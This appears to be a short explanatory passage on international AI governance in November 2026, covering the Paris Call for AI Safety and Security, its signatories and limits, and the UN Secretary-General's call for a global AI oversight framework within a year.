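Two appeals in November 2026 called for governments to cooperate. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings could still help, because a developer that hears about a rival's incident within days can check its own agents for the same fault.

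On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The EU took almost 39 months to pass its AI Act, even though its members already shared a parliament and a court. At the recent rate, developers would set about seven more capability records before the November 2027 deadline. Even if countries met that deadline, they would still have to ratify the framework and set up its oversight body.
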